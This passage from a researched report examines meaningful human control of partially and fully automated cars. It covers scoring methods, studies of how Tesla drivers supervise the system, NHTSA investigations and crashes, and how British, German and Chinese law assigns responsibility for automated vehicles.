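The driver then scores 1, the lower of 1 and 4, and the designer scores 1, the lower of 5 and 1, so the car scores 1. This score can never exceed the lower of the two separate best scores, so on these two aspects the published method can overrate a car but can't underrate it. A safety team whose members actually share what they know could count as one person. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes the cascade as evaluating how far each potential human agent can exert meaningful control, which is closer to this version than to the published rule.

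Aspect A has a different problem. If only people can be scored, a driverless taxi gets 0 for operational control because nobody steers it, and so 0 overall, no matter how well its engineers understand it or how readily they answer for it. But the theory is supposed to allow control without an operator. In the dual-mode example, Santoni de Sio and colleagues give the automated system scores of 5 and 4, even though their rule is to score humans. If software can be scored too, a 5 means only that something is driving the car. It would probably be best to drop aspect A when scoring driverless cars.

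### Who gives the scores

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked five experts on meaningful human control about using the cascade with firefighting robots. Most found it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. But they regarded the scores as subjective, and some thought the method missed parts of tracing unless adapted to the case. All five preferred looking at the separate scores to relying on the final one.

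The experts also rejected the idea of a pass mark and thought designers should aim as high as possible. This is sensible advice for designers, but a vehicle authority has to either approve a vehicle or reject it. If it can't say whether a score of 3 is good enough, it will have to decide on some other basis.

One expert suggested that an evaluator describe a situation, ask the operator what the robot will do, and then run the situation to see whether she was right. This could make the scores less subjective, and it would work well for cars. If 50 owners predicted what their car would do behind a cyclist, at roadworks and at a faded lane marking, and were right 40% of the time, the result would be much more informative than a panel's opinion that they deserve a 2. The test would have to be repeated for each kind of situation, since knowing how a car behaves at roadworks is little help in predicting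 how it behaves near cyclists.

Asking drivers to rate themselves would be less reliable. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier evaluations relied on analysing crashes afterwards or on interviews not designed to measure meaningful human control. They put 24 drivers in a simulator, where the car overtook other vehicles on a two-lane road. In every automated trial it headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away. After each trial the drivers rated, from 1 to 10, how responsible they felt and how well they and the car understood each other.

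The drivers felt quite responsible under both steering arrangements tested. George and colleagues conclude that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel it, even though the system's limits may have made the job harder. The drivers also tended to feel that the car understood them better when the steering wheel resisted them less, although the software never adapted to anyone.

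The authors treat the results as preliminary because the participants were all under 37, were students and researchers from one university, and were never in danger. Still, the results suggest that aspect D is easy to improve. A carmaker might raise drivers' sense of responsibility with a single sentence on the dashboard, without teaching them anything about when the car will fail.

### What eleven experts found missing

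Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, argue that current practice falls short of meaningful human control in how companies design cars, governments regulate them and people use them. They draw on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts thought drivers of level 2 and level 3 cars often trusted the system too much and misunderstood their own role. Some drivers didn't know which mode the car was in.

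They blamed manufacturers for overstating what their systems can do, and regulators for driving tests that still deal mainly with ordinary driving. They also worried that cars have too little backup for when the driver fails to step in, and that competition, especially in China and the United States, leads companies to promise too much too early. They made another point that bears directly on tracing, which is that a law can name someone as liable who has no real ability to prevent the harm, and the underlying problem may then persist.

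The workshop produced a list of concerns and no measurements. The participants broadly agreed on every item but didn't say which mattered most. Their criticism of level 3 also seems to assume a stricter duty than the SAE standard sets, since Calvert and Zgonnikov say the level 3 driver must stay vigilant at all times. It isn't surprising that drivers misunderstand their job if experts on automated driving can describe it differently from the standard.

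### Names and warnings

Many buyers first learn about a system from its name. BMW called its level 2 system Highway Assistant and its level 3 system Personal Pilot L3, so that buyers could at least tell them apart. In Tesla's American name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the word "Supervised" contradicts much of what "Full Self-Driving" implies.

Tesla gave up the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe in October 2026. The German transport ministry called it "somewhat misleading" on 6 October, and three days later Reuters found that Tesla's European websites were calling the system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla v Evropě ustoupila Berlínu a škrtla „Full Self-Driving“* (2026). There was no known order or fine. Tesla proposed the change itself after talks with German officials, and Germany promised in return to support the system in the EU vote. Claims Journal's *Tesla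 Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) also presents the change as a way of winning approval. *Tesla отказалась от упоминания «Полностью автономное вождение» в Европе* (2026) reports that Italian officials had complained that the name and advertising could make people think the car had a higher level of automation.

The new name is clearly better, but it changed nothing in the software, so it doesn't address France's objection to how the system monitors the driver's attention. Reports differ on whether Tesla's more basic system is still called Autopilot. Centrum.cz says it is, while 24 часа's *„Тесла“ промени името на своя асистент за шофиране в Европа след критики*, which relies on the German news agency DPA, says Tesla had already dropped that name after legal disputes.

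American courts have not settled whether Tesla's marketing deceived its customers. In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that buyers could not sue Tesla as a class for allegedly misleading them into thinking its cars could fully drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that the buyers had all seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court decided whether they could sue together, not whether the statement was true. The ruling points to a practical difficulty for tracing, because nobody can be sure what a particular driver has read about her car.

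The warnings in the manual are a poor substitute. Tesla's 2016 manual told owners that "many unforeseen circumstances" could impair Autopilot and that they should be ready to act immediately. On Matthias's account, instructions make an owner responsible because they tell her what the machine will do. A warning that the car might fail at any time, for reasons the maker hasn't foreseen, tells the driver that she is responsible but leaves her to discover the car's limits for herself. A warning that the car may not detect a lorry crossing the road ahead would be far more useful, and the maker is much better placed than the driver to write it.

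### Whether drivers can learn the job

Training might give drivers the knowledge that names and warnings don't. The experts at the workshop wanted driving tests to cover automation and wanted drivers to keep being assessed after they pass, as some professionals are. They suggested short training modules and more use of simulators. They also wanted authorities to certify software updates as well as new cars, because an update can change how a car behaves overnight, and its driver may then no longer understand it.

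Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that a separate focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners was more sceptical. The examiners thought driver assistance systems were coming onto the market improperly, because nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that drivers understood them. The dealer, the driving school and the carmaker can therefore each assume that someone else has explained the system.

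They disagreed about what to do. Some doubted that people could learn these tasks at all, and thought the driver shouldn't be responsible at this point. Others preferred drivers to learn from experience, which leaves open who is responsible for the car while they are inexperienced. As a group, they wanted systems to be intuitive, easy and even fun to use. They didn't want monitoring to be one of the driver's main tasks or part of driver training, because it would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everybody has.

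Eleven people in one country are a small sample, and the systems have changed a lot since they met. But examiners spend their working lives watching ordinary people drive, so their doubts deserve some weight. The two groups may also have had different things in mind. An hour with an instructor could plausibly teach a driver to tell which mode her car is in and what its cameras tend to miss. It is much less likely to teach her to stay alert through two uneventful hours on a motorway. If the examiners are right about that, better training would help drivers understand their cars but wouldn't make them capable of supervising them, and the carmaker couldn't meet its own responsibility by sending them on a course.

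## What drivers do when their task is to supervise

Psychologists have long doubted that people can supervise machines well. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) quote Tesla's warning to owners before they tried Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of its city-driving system. The software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so owners had to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road constantly and be ready to act at once. Most people could probably do this for ten minutes, but it is much less clear that they could do it for two hours in a car that almost never needs them to intervene.

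### Why watching is harder than driving

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Suryana and colleagues summarise her argument, automation makes operators less engaged and more dependent on the machine, and their manual skills decline. A designer automates a task partly because people do it imperfectly, then relies on the same people to step in when the machine fails, at the hardest moments and with less practice than before.

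Young and Stanton later attributed fading attention to what they call mental underload. When a task demands little, a person's capacity for attention shrinks, so less of it is available when the demand suddenly rises. A driver who only supervises no longer makes the constant small steering corrections that would keep her attention on the road.

This can make better software more dangerous. If the software makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles and the driver fails to catch a share *m* of them, then

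crashes per million miles = e × m

Suppose the software makes 100 such errors and the driver misses 1% of them, causing one crash. An update cuts the errors to 20, but the driver now trusts the car more and misses 10%, causing two crashes. These numbers are invented, and the driver's attention may not drop that much. If she missed only 3% after the update, crashes would fall to 0.6. Whether an update reduces crashes therefore depends partly on how much less attentive drivers become, which nobody can work out from the software alone.

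Automation also affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that they are starting and controlling an action. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which this feeling weakened as automation increased, and in which people who didn't feel they had caused something were less willing to accept moral responsibility for it. A supervising driver may therefore know that she is responsible for the car but not feel that she is causing what it does.

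Heikoop and colleagues compared drivers' skills with the tasks that automation leaves them and found the greatest mismatch at level 3. Unlike a level 2 driver, a level 3 driver is allowed to take her eyes off the road, so she may be reading when the takeover request comes. She then has to put the book down, work out where the other cars are and start steering. If this takes her five seconds at 110 km/h, the car travels about 150 metres. The system keeps driving in the meantime, but that only helps if it has detected the problem.

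### What Tesla drivers say they do

Sina Nordhoff interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. The interviews averaged 78 minutes. Suryana and colleagues then used 99 of the transcripts, leaving out four interviews conducted in German, to judge whether these systems met the tracking and tracing conditions.

The researchers took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions. A driver should know to stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, should be able to correct the car, and should accept responsibility for it. The researchers grouped the answers and counted how many drivers gave each kind.

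| Requirement | Kind of answer | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands on the wheel | Keeps both hands on it | 39 |
| | Keeps one hand on it | 13 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Staying alert | Describes watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Describes alertness on highways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Ready to correct the car | Describes control of the steering wheel | 19 |
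| | Describes control of the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 28 |
| Responsibility | Agrees to keep control and responsibility | 19 |

The table counts how many drivers mentioned each thing, so the last row doesn't mean that the other 80 drivers refused responsibility. Up to four drivers could have blamed the car for everything without that answer appearing in the table, because Suryana and colleagues kept only the kinds of answer that at least five drivers gave.

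When asked about their alertness and readiness, drivers most often said it depended on the system. They watched Full Self-Driving Beta closely, and one described being "hyper aware" with it. They relaxed with Autopilot, which they used mostly on highways and trusted more. One driver had noticed reading roadside signs they would never have had time for before. Another had grown comfortable with the system and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads.

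This is roughly what Bainbridge's argument predicts, since drivers paid less attention to the system that made fewer mistakes. Their response is sensible up to a point, just as a passenger watches the road more closely beside a learner than beside an experienced driver. But drivers had relaxed most on the roads where cars go fastest, and a rare error at highway speed may leave very little time to correct it.

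Some drivers said the opposite, that automation made them more attentive. Without having to keep the car centred in its lane, they looked further ahead, checked their mirrors more often and got less tired. This is plausible, and underload may not affect everyone equally. But people are poor judges of their own alertness. One driver admitted to using Autopilot while exhausted and thought their awareness of the traffic had still been pretty good.

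The drivers who discussed responsibility accepted that they were responsible, and one expected that blaming Autopilot for a crash would fail in court. But accepting responsibility did not reliably keep people watching the road. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully satisfy either condition of meaningful human control.

This conclusion goes slightly further than the evidence on tracing. The researchers looked for the responsible, knowledgeable person only among drivers, because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. The tracing condition also allows that person to be a designer, and interviews with customers can't show whether anyone at Tesla qualifies. The interviews do show that drivers often don't do the job as described.

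The tracking results are harder to interpret. Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features and assessed, for each remark, whether the feature worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. For lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, the answer to both was yes in more than 80% of cases. Emergency braking and collision warnings did less well. Drivers praised them for detecting things the drivers had missed, but also described "phantom braking", when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and a failure to react to a piece of wood on the road.

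Drivers sometimes disliked a feature even when it worked as Tesla intended. One car warned of a collision with a vehicle about 200 metres ahead that had plenty of time to turn out of the way. Another stayed correctly in its lane but passed so close to parked vehicles that the driver felt very unsafe. In both cases, the car responded better to its maker's reasons than to its driver's.

But features like emergency braking don't count as driving automation on the SAE scale, and a car without Autopilot can have them. So the study's tracking results are partly about ordinary safety equipment, although many of the remarks categorized as lane keeping were about Autopilot's steering.

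*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, classified remarks about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane by whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Among the remarks that also mentioned safety, drivers felt safe in all 41 where the car had done what they wanted. Where it hadn't, they felt unsafe in 37 and safe in 13.

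Those 13 fall into two rather different groups. Some drivers felt safe because they could easily step in. One braked whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, which is how supervision is supposed to work. Another almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Other drivers assumed that the car's decisions were better than their own. One watched it move into a lane that didn't look any faster, found ten seconds later that it was, and decided that this had happened too often to be coincidence. Deferring to the car is harmless when the choice is between lanes, but it would be dangerous in a silent failure, when the driver has to realize within a second or two that the car is wrong.

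Drivers may also overestimate their ability to step in. Suryana and colleagues cite research by Paula and colleagues in which 78% of drivers could not override phantom braking.

Nordhoff found the interviewees through Tesla groups on sites such as Reddit and Facebook and through their friends, so many were probably enthusiasts with some reason to speak well of the car. Tesla had also chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores, which would make them more careful than most. Both facts suggest that these drivers should, if anything, have described better supervision than average, which makes the lapses they admitted to more telling. The interviews can't show how common such lapses are among Tesla's other customers, or whether any of the lapses led to a crash. People recalling their own driving on a video call may also leave out the worst of it.

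### A wheel that pushes back

George and colleagues observed what 24 drivers did in the seconds after a silent failure. Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car stayed at 50 km/h, and there were no working pedals. In each trial, which took less than two minutes, the car had to overtake nine slower vehicles on a rural road while five others came the other way.

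After one trial of ordinary steering, each driver did eight with automation, four in each of two modes:

- Shared control: the driver and the system steer together the whole time. The driver feels the system pushing the wheel towards its chosen path and can push against it.
- Traded control: the system steers alone until the driver applies enough force to the wheel. It then lets go completely, and gradually takes over again once the driver has stopped steering for more than a second.

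The silent failure involving the motorcyclist occurred in all 192 automated trials. George and colleagues measured how close each driver came to a collision but did not report how many crashed. They had predicted that shared control would do better on eight measures of driving, and it did on four. The differences below are in standard deviations so that measures on different scales can be compared.

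| Measure | Result with shared control | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the motorcyclist if both kept the same speed and direction, so a longer time is safer. The other four measures, including how smoothly the car moved and how far it strayed from the software's path, showed no clear difference.

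The two largest differences may be partly due to how George and colleagues defined a reaction and an intervention. With traded control, drivers had to take the steering away from the system, while with shared control, the driver and system only had to push in opposite directions, which easily happens when someone is already holding a wheel that moves by itself. The difference in time to collision doesn't have this problem, so although it is the smallest of the four, it is probably the best evidence that shared control left drivers in less danger.

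The drivers tended to rate shared control higher for safety, trust, having enough control, understanding the car and working together with it. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because they had made no predictions about them. The two modes did not differ clearly in how responsible drivers felt or how well they thought the car understood them.

Most of their predictions about the ratings failed. They expected 15 links between a driver's behaviour and a rating, but confirmed only one, between a less resistant wheel and feeling understood by the car. Testing 15 links at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 0.75 links by chance alone (15 × 0.05), so a single success would normally mean little. But this one had a p-value of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about once in a thousand tests, so it is probably real.

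George and colleagues point out that carefully tuning the steering might be enough to make drivers feel understood, without software that adapts to them. A wheel that resists less is also easier to take over, but a carmaker could use the same tuning to sell cars that people trust more than they should.

Drivers who reacted later to the failure also felt more in control, a significant but unexpected link. George and colleagues doubt that feeling in control made drivers complacent and slow to react, because shared control produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings for control. They suggest instead that reacting late requires a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in charge. The evidence for this link is weaker, because with 15 tests a result this strong would appear by chance about a fifth of the time. If the link is real, a company that chose a design by asking customers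 whether they felt in control could choose the one in which they react too late.

In their written comments, some drivers said they felt less responsible on a straight, quiet stretch, and more responsible when overtaking or when they distrusted the system. One driver felt less responsible with traded control because their hands had nothing to do, and another felt less responsible with shared control because they felt forced into certain moves.

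The experiment shows fairly well how the design of the steering affects a driver who is ready for trouble, but not whether drivers stay ready. George and colleagues had told the drivers that the software might cause collisions, it then failed in every trial, and the automated driving lasted less than a quarter of an hour in total. A Tesla owner might go through months of dull driving before a failure this serious. She would also have a brake pedal, which many people would use first. The quick reactions with shared control are therefore close to a best case.

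### Whether the car can tell if anyone is watching

If people can't stay alert for hours unaided, it is fair to require this of them only when the car helps. To help, the car must first detect whether the driver is paying attention.

The Teslas in the interview study checked drivers' attention mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel, which can show at most that a hand is there. Several drivers treated the check as something to satisfy rather than as a reminder to watch the road, and some admitted to tricking it. Suryana and colleagues conclude that such basic checks make complacency easier, and they recommend using several kinds of check together. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should do better, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

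A car has to correct a driver's inattention as well as detect it. George McGee's 23 strikeouts before the Key Largo crash show that a car can detect inattention repeatedly without changing what its driver does.

In a more recent crash, just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Nobody had independently confirmed that the system was active. If he was right, the vehicle's logs might show whether the monitoring failed to detect that he was asleep, or detected it and failed to stop the car in time.

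Crashes like this are poor evidence of how well monitoring works in general, because there is no crash to investigate when an alert wakes a driver and she brakes. A fair test would compare crashes per mile in similar cars with stricter and weaker monitoring, on the same kinds of road and with similar owners. If the owners differed, the comparison might only show that careful people buy cars with stricter monitoring.

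### When the car cannot see and does not say so

Even a driver who is awake and watching may not know that the car can no longer detect its surroundings properly. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating this problem in Teslas since October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the agency upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

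In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In some of them, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

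A late warning is of little use. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels about 42 metres before she brakes and about 55 metres while it stops. So she needs the warning when the stationary vehicle is still about 97 metres away, roughly three and a half seconds before the car would hit it at that speed. If she has to look up from something first, she needs longer.

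What the driver can see also matters. Thick dust may blind both her and the cameras, and any driver who can't see should slow down without being told. Glare is more deceptive because it may blind a camera while leaving her with a reasonable view. She may then see the stopped vehicle clearly and assume that the car has detected it too. An attentive driver would still brake once the car got too close, whatever the reason, so the lack of a warning doesn't excuse someone who wasn't looking. But it does leave the driver less time to respond than if she had known she needed to intervene.

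NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The second possibility is more surprising, given how often Tesla tells owners to supervise. It also fits less well with the interviews, in which drivers knew they were responsible, although those drivers were unusually well informed. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to detect that its view is obscured, and how long it then takes to alert the driver or switch itself off. Anyone judging whether the driver had a fair chance to step in would need to know these intervals.

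Tesla has since changed the software. It began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company said that a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the problem with glare. By March 2026, NHTSA still had no information about when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it.

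The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is probably too low, and it is not a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also lacks the number of miles driven with the system on, and asked Tesla in the July letter for monthly figures. Until it has a reliable crash count and the mileage, the investigation can show that the warnings sometimes fail and how they fail, but not whether supervised driving in poor visibility is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The defect remains an allegation. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns the cars' driving rather than their warnings, and covers more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using the system.

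### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, where the speed limit was 30 mph (48 km/h). The street ended at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on.

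The driver was right that he had engaged Full Self-Driving, as the federal accident investigators' preliminary report confirms (NTSB, 2026, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*). But the car's data indicated that he had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The crash happened in daylight on a dry road. The driver says that he passed out, and he faces a manslaughter charge (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

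If the data are right, the car responded to the driver's foot, as a level 2 car is built to do and as McGee's did in Key Largo. That would mean the problem was not a software mistake that an inattentive supervisor failed to catch. Pressing the wrong pedal is also an old error that can happen without automation. On 4 December 2026 NHTSA refused to take a step that could have led to a recall of about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration, because it had concluded that driver error probably caused the reported incidents (Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*).

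Supervision could still have played some part. A driver whose feet have been idle for half an hour may be more likely to press the wrong pedal in a hurry, and one who rests a foot on the accelerator to override phantom braking could press it down if he loses consciousness. Nobody has shown that either happened in Katy. An override also doesn't settle the design question of whether the car should have responded with full power on a street that was about to end.

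The crash also shows how little it means to say a system was "engaged". For its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts any crash in those conditions in which Full Self-Driving was on at some point between 15 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. The rule is sensible because the figures would otherwise omit crashes in which the software switched off one second before impact. But 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 470 metres, is also ample time for a driver to take over and cause a crash entirely by himself.

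In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more American deaths in federal records that list Autopilot or FSD as engaged. The public versions of those records are redacted, and readers can't tell from the word "engaged" whether the software failed, the driver stopped watching, or someone was pressing the accelerator.

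## Which human the law makes answerable, in the car or at a distance

Under some newer traffic laws, the person who must answer for what the car did depends largely on whether the automated system was engaged. Britain, Germany, China and California differ on who that should be.

| Place | Level 2 | Level 3, system engaged | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The driver | An authorised company, for how the car drives; the person in the seat, for taking over when told to | The authorised company and a licensed operator |
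| Germany | The driver | The driver, although she may look away | The vehicle's keeper, a technical supervisor and the maker, each for their own duties |
| China (draft law) | The driver | The maker or importer, for traffic violations | The maker or importer, for traffic violations |
| California (notices from July 2026) | The driver | No specific rule in the notice procedure | The maker |

These rules concern different kinds of accountability. The British immunity covers criminal charges, and the Chinese draft assigns responsibility for traffic violations. German law divides duties and liability for damages, while a Californian notice starts a regulatory inquiry.

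The four agree that the driver is answerable at level 2, where the car only assists. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, looking away from the road in such a car can still count as negligence. The Chinese draft applies the ordinary rules to these cars. This approach is clear and easy to enforce, but a law can't keep drivers alert.

A jury found Tesla partly responsible for a crash in Key Largo, on a road Autopilot was not meant for. Two rules in the Chinese draft would have helped there if they applied to level 2 systems like Autopilot. They cover only systems that do the whole driving task, so the chapter gives the least help to drivers who must supervise the system, although they have the hardest job. In an unofficial translation of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, Article 96 requires makers to ensure that automated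 driving can't be switched on outside the conditions it was designed for, and Article 102 forbids advertising that misdescribes those conditions.

### The seconds around a takeover request

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car the "user-in-charge". She has to be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it. While an authorised feature is driving, she commits no offence arising from how the car drives. Her condition and qualifications don't count as part of how it drives, so she could presumably still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed.

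This immunity can end when the car issues a "transition demand", which PACTS (2024), a British transport safety body, defines as a timed demand that she take control. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, she loses the immunity when the transition period ends, but only if the car issued the demand as its authorisation requires.

Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h comes to roadworks and gives her ten seconds to take over, in which it covers 250 metres.

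- After four seconds, before she has responded, the car clips a barrier. She has committed no offence.
- She takes the wheel after six seconds, and a second later the car hits a barrier that the system had already steered it towards. She is still protected, unless the crash also resulted from her driving worse than a careful and competent driver would have done in the circumstances.
- She is asleep, and the car hits something after twelve seconds. She has no immunity, though a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence.

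The phrase "in the circumstances" matters in the second case because a court can consider that she had only one second and a badly placed car.

German law treats her as the driver throughout, because she switched the system on. Under the road traffic act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*), she may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but she must stay receptive enough to take over when the system asks, at once and without culpable hesitation. If she took six seconds because she was putting down a book, a court would have to decide whether that was too long.

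The system must prompt the driver to take over with "sufficient" time to spare, but the act doesn't specify how many seconds. The consumer federation vzbv complained about the missing definition in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), when the rule was still a draft. In a claim for damages, the uncertainty puts the driver at a disadvantage. The law presumes that she was at fault until she proves that she took proper care, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The car must at least record when the system was on and when it prompted her to take over, which should help to distinguish a slow response from a late prompt.

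The two countries differ most over failures in which the car does not ask the driver to take over. A German driver must also take over without being asked if she notices, or obvious circumstances ought to make her notice, that the system is operating outside its intended conditions. In Britain, the period after which her immunity ends does not start until the car issues a demand. The German rule is reasonable for a loud bang or a windscreen covered in snow. It is much harder to apply to faded lane markings, which a driver legally reading a book would not see, however obvious they are to anyone watching the road. The British rule fits better with what a driver can be expected to know after being told she may look away.

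China's draft has a chapter on automated vehicles that doesn't mention takeover requests. Under Article 97, the maker or importer answers for a traffic violation committed while the system is active, and must prove any claim that the violation had nothing to do with the system. So at the roadworks, the maker would answer for a violation after four seconds. Once she had taken the wheel and the system was off, the ordinary rules would apply to her, even if the system had left her in a hopeless position.

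This gives a maker some reason to design a system that hands over early and switches off quickly. The draft could avoid this by also covering violations just after the system switches off, as American regulators do when counting crashes, or by adopting Britain's test for the moments after a handover. The draft leaves the details of handling violations to later rules, so the ministries involved may still address this.

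The chapter on automated vehicles also doesn't say whether a level 3 driver may look away. Article 64 forbids drivers to watch videos while driving, and the chapter doesn't clearly exempt someone whose car is driving itself. If a driver watches a film and then misses a takeover request, it isn't clear whether she has broken that rule or whether the maker is answerable for what the car does next.

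A separate Chinese safety standard, which covers the engineering, will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready and able to take over, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) adds that if the driver doesn't respond, perhaps because of a stroke, the car must be able to change lanes and park out of the way of traffic by itself. S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* gives 1 July 2027 as the planned starting date.

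The standard would probably do more to protect a sleeping driver than any rule about blame. It also sharpens the legal contrast, because the system is presumably still active while a Chinese car is parking itself, so the maker would answer for violations, whereas in Britain the sleeper's immunity would already have ended. The British rule gives people a reason to stay awake, but makers are better able to plan for drivers who don't, and the Chinese rule gives them a reason to do so.

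Neither scheme was complete when lawmakers wrote it. China's legislature took comments on its draft until 26 September 2026, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). In Britain, the section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that defines the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law. The Act also requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for these cars, in consultation with representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The consultation gives cyclists and pedestrians some say, through whichever organisations the minister chooses, before any company applies the principles to a car.

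### When nobody on board is driving

According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, Britain makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for how each self-driving vehicle drives. A public register will show which entity is responsible for which vehicle, so an injured cyclist would know whom to ask. If the vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it. The company, unlike a passenger, can also change the software. But the register can't show whether anyone inside the company meets the tracing condition.

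German law comes closer to naming a person. Every driverless vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", who must be a human being and must be able to switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. The car may not simply cross. It has to:

1. Stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights.
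2. Propose a way of continuing and send the supervisor enough data to judge it.
3. Wait for her decision. She has to approve the manoeuvre if the data let her assess the situation and it wouldn't endanger traffic.

If she prescribes a manoeuvre of her own, the car must check it and reject it if it would endanger anyone. The car must also bring itself to a safe stop if the radio link fails.

This is a much fairer job than supervising a level 2 car. The car is stationary, so she has time. The maker must offer training in how the system works, and the federal vehicle authority may ask for her name and proof of her qualifications. She also has the authority to say no. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain, she is liable only if someone shows that she breached her duties at least negligently, whereas a level 3 driver is presumed to be at fault. But she can do nothing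 if a car travelling at 50 km/h fails to detect a cyclist and so never alerts her.

German law mainly determines who pays for crashes of that sort. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or the company running it, is liable for damage whether or not anyone was at fault, so victims don't have to prove a software error. Liability for injuries is capped at €10 million, twice the ordinary limit. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer and may demand the recorded data if a legal claim depends on it.

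The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, but it often fails because it can't prove what went wrong in the software. If that keeps happening, the maker won't pay for crashes even though it is best able to prevent them. New EU rules should help, because they explicitly treat software as a product and are meant to ease the burden of proof when a system's complexity makes a defect too hard to show. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt them.

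In *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (2021), Kleemann and Arzt argue that the act puts most duties on keepers and that a private person who wanted a driverless car for her own use could hardly meet them. The keeper has to maintain the automated systems and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, which a taxi company can do but a family probably can't. The arrangement was still largely untested in late April 2026 because no vehicle in Germany had a level 4 operating permit.

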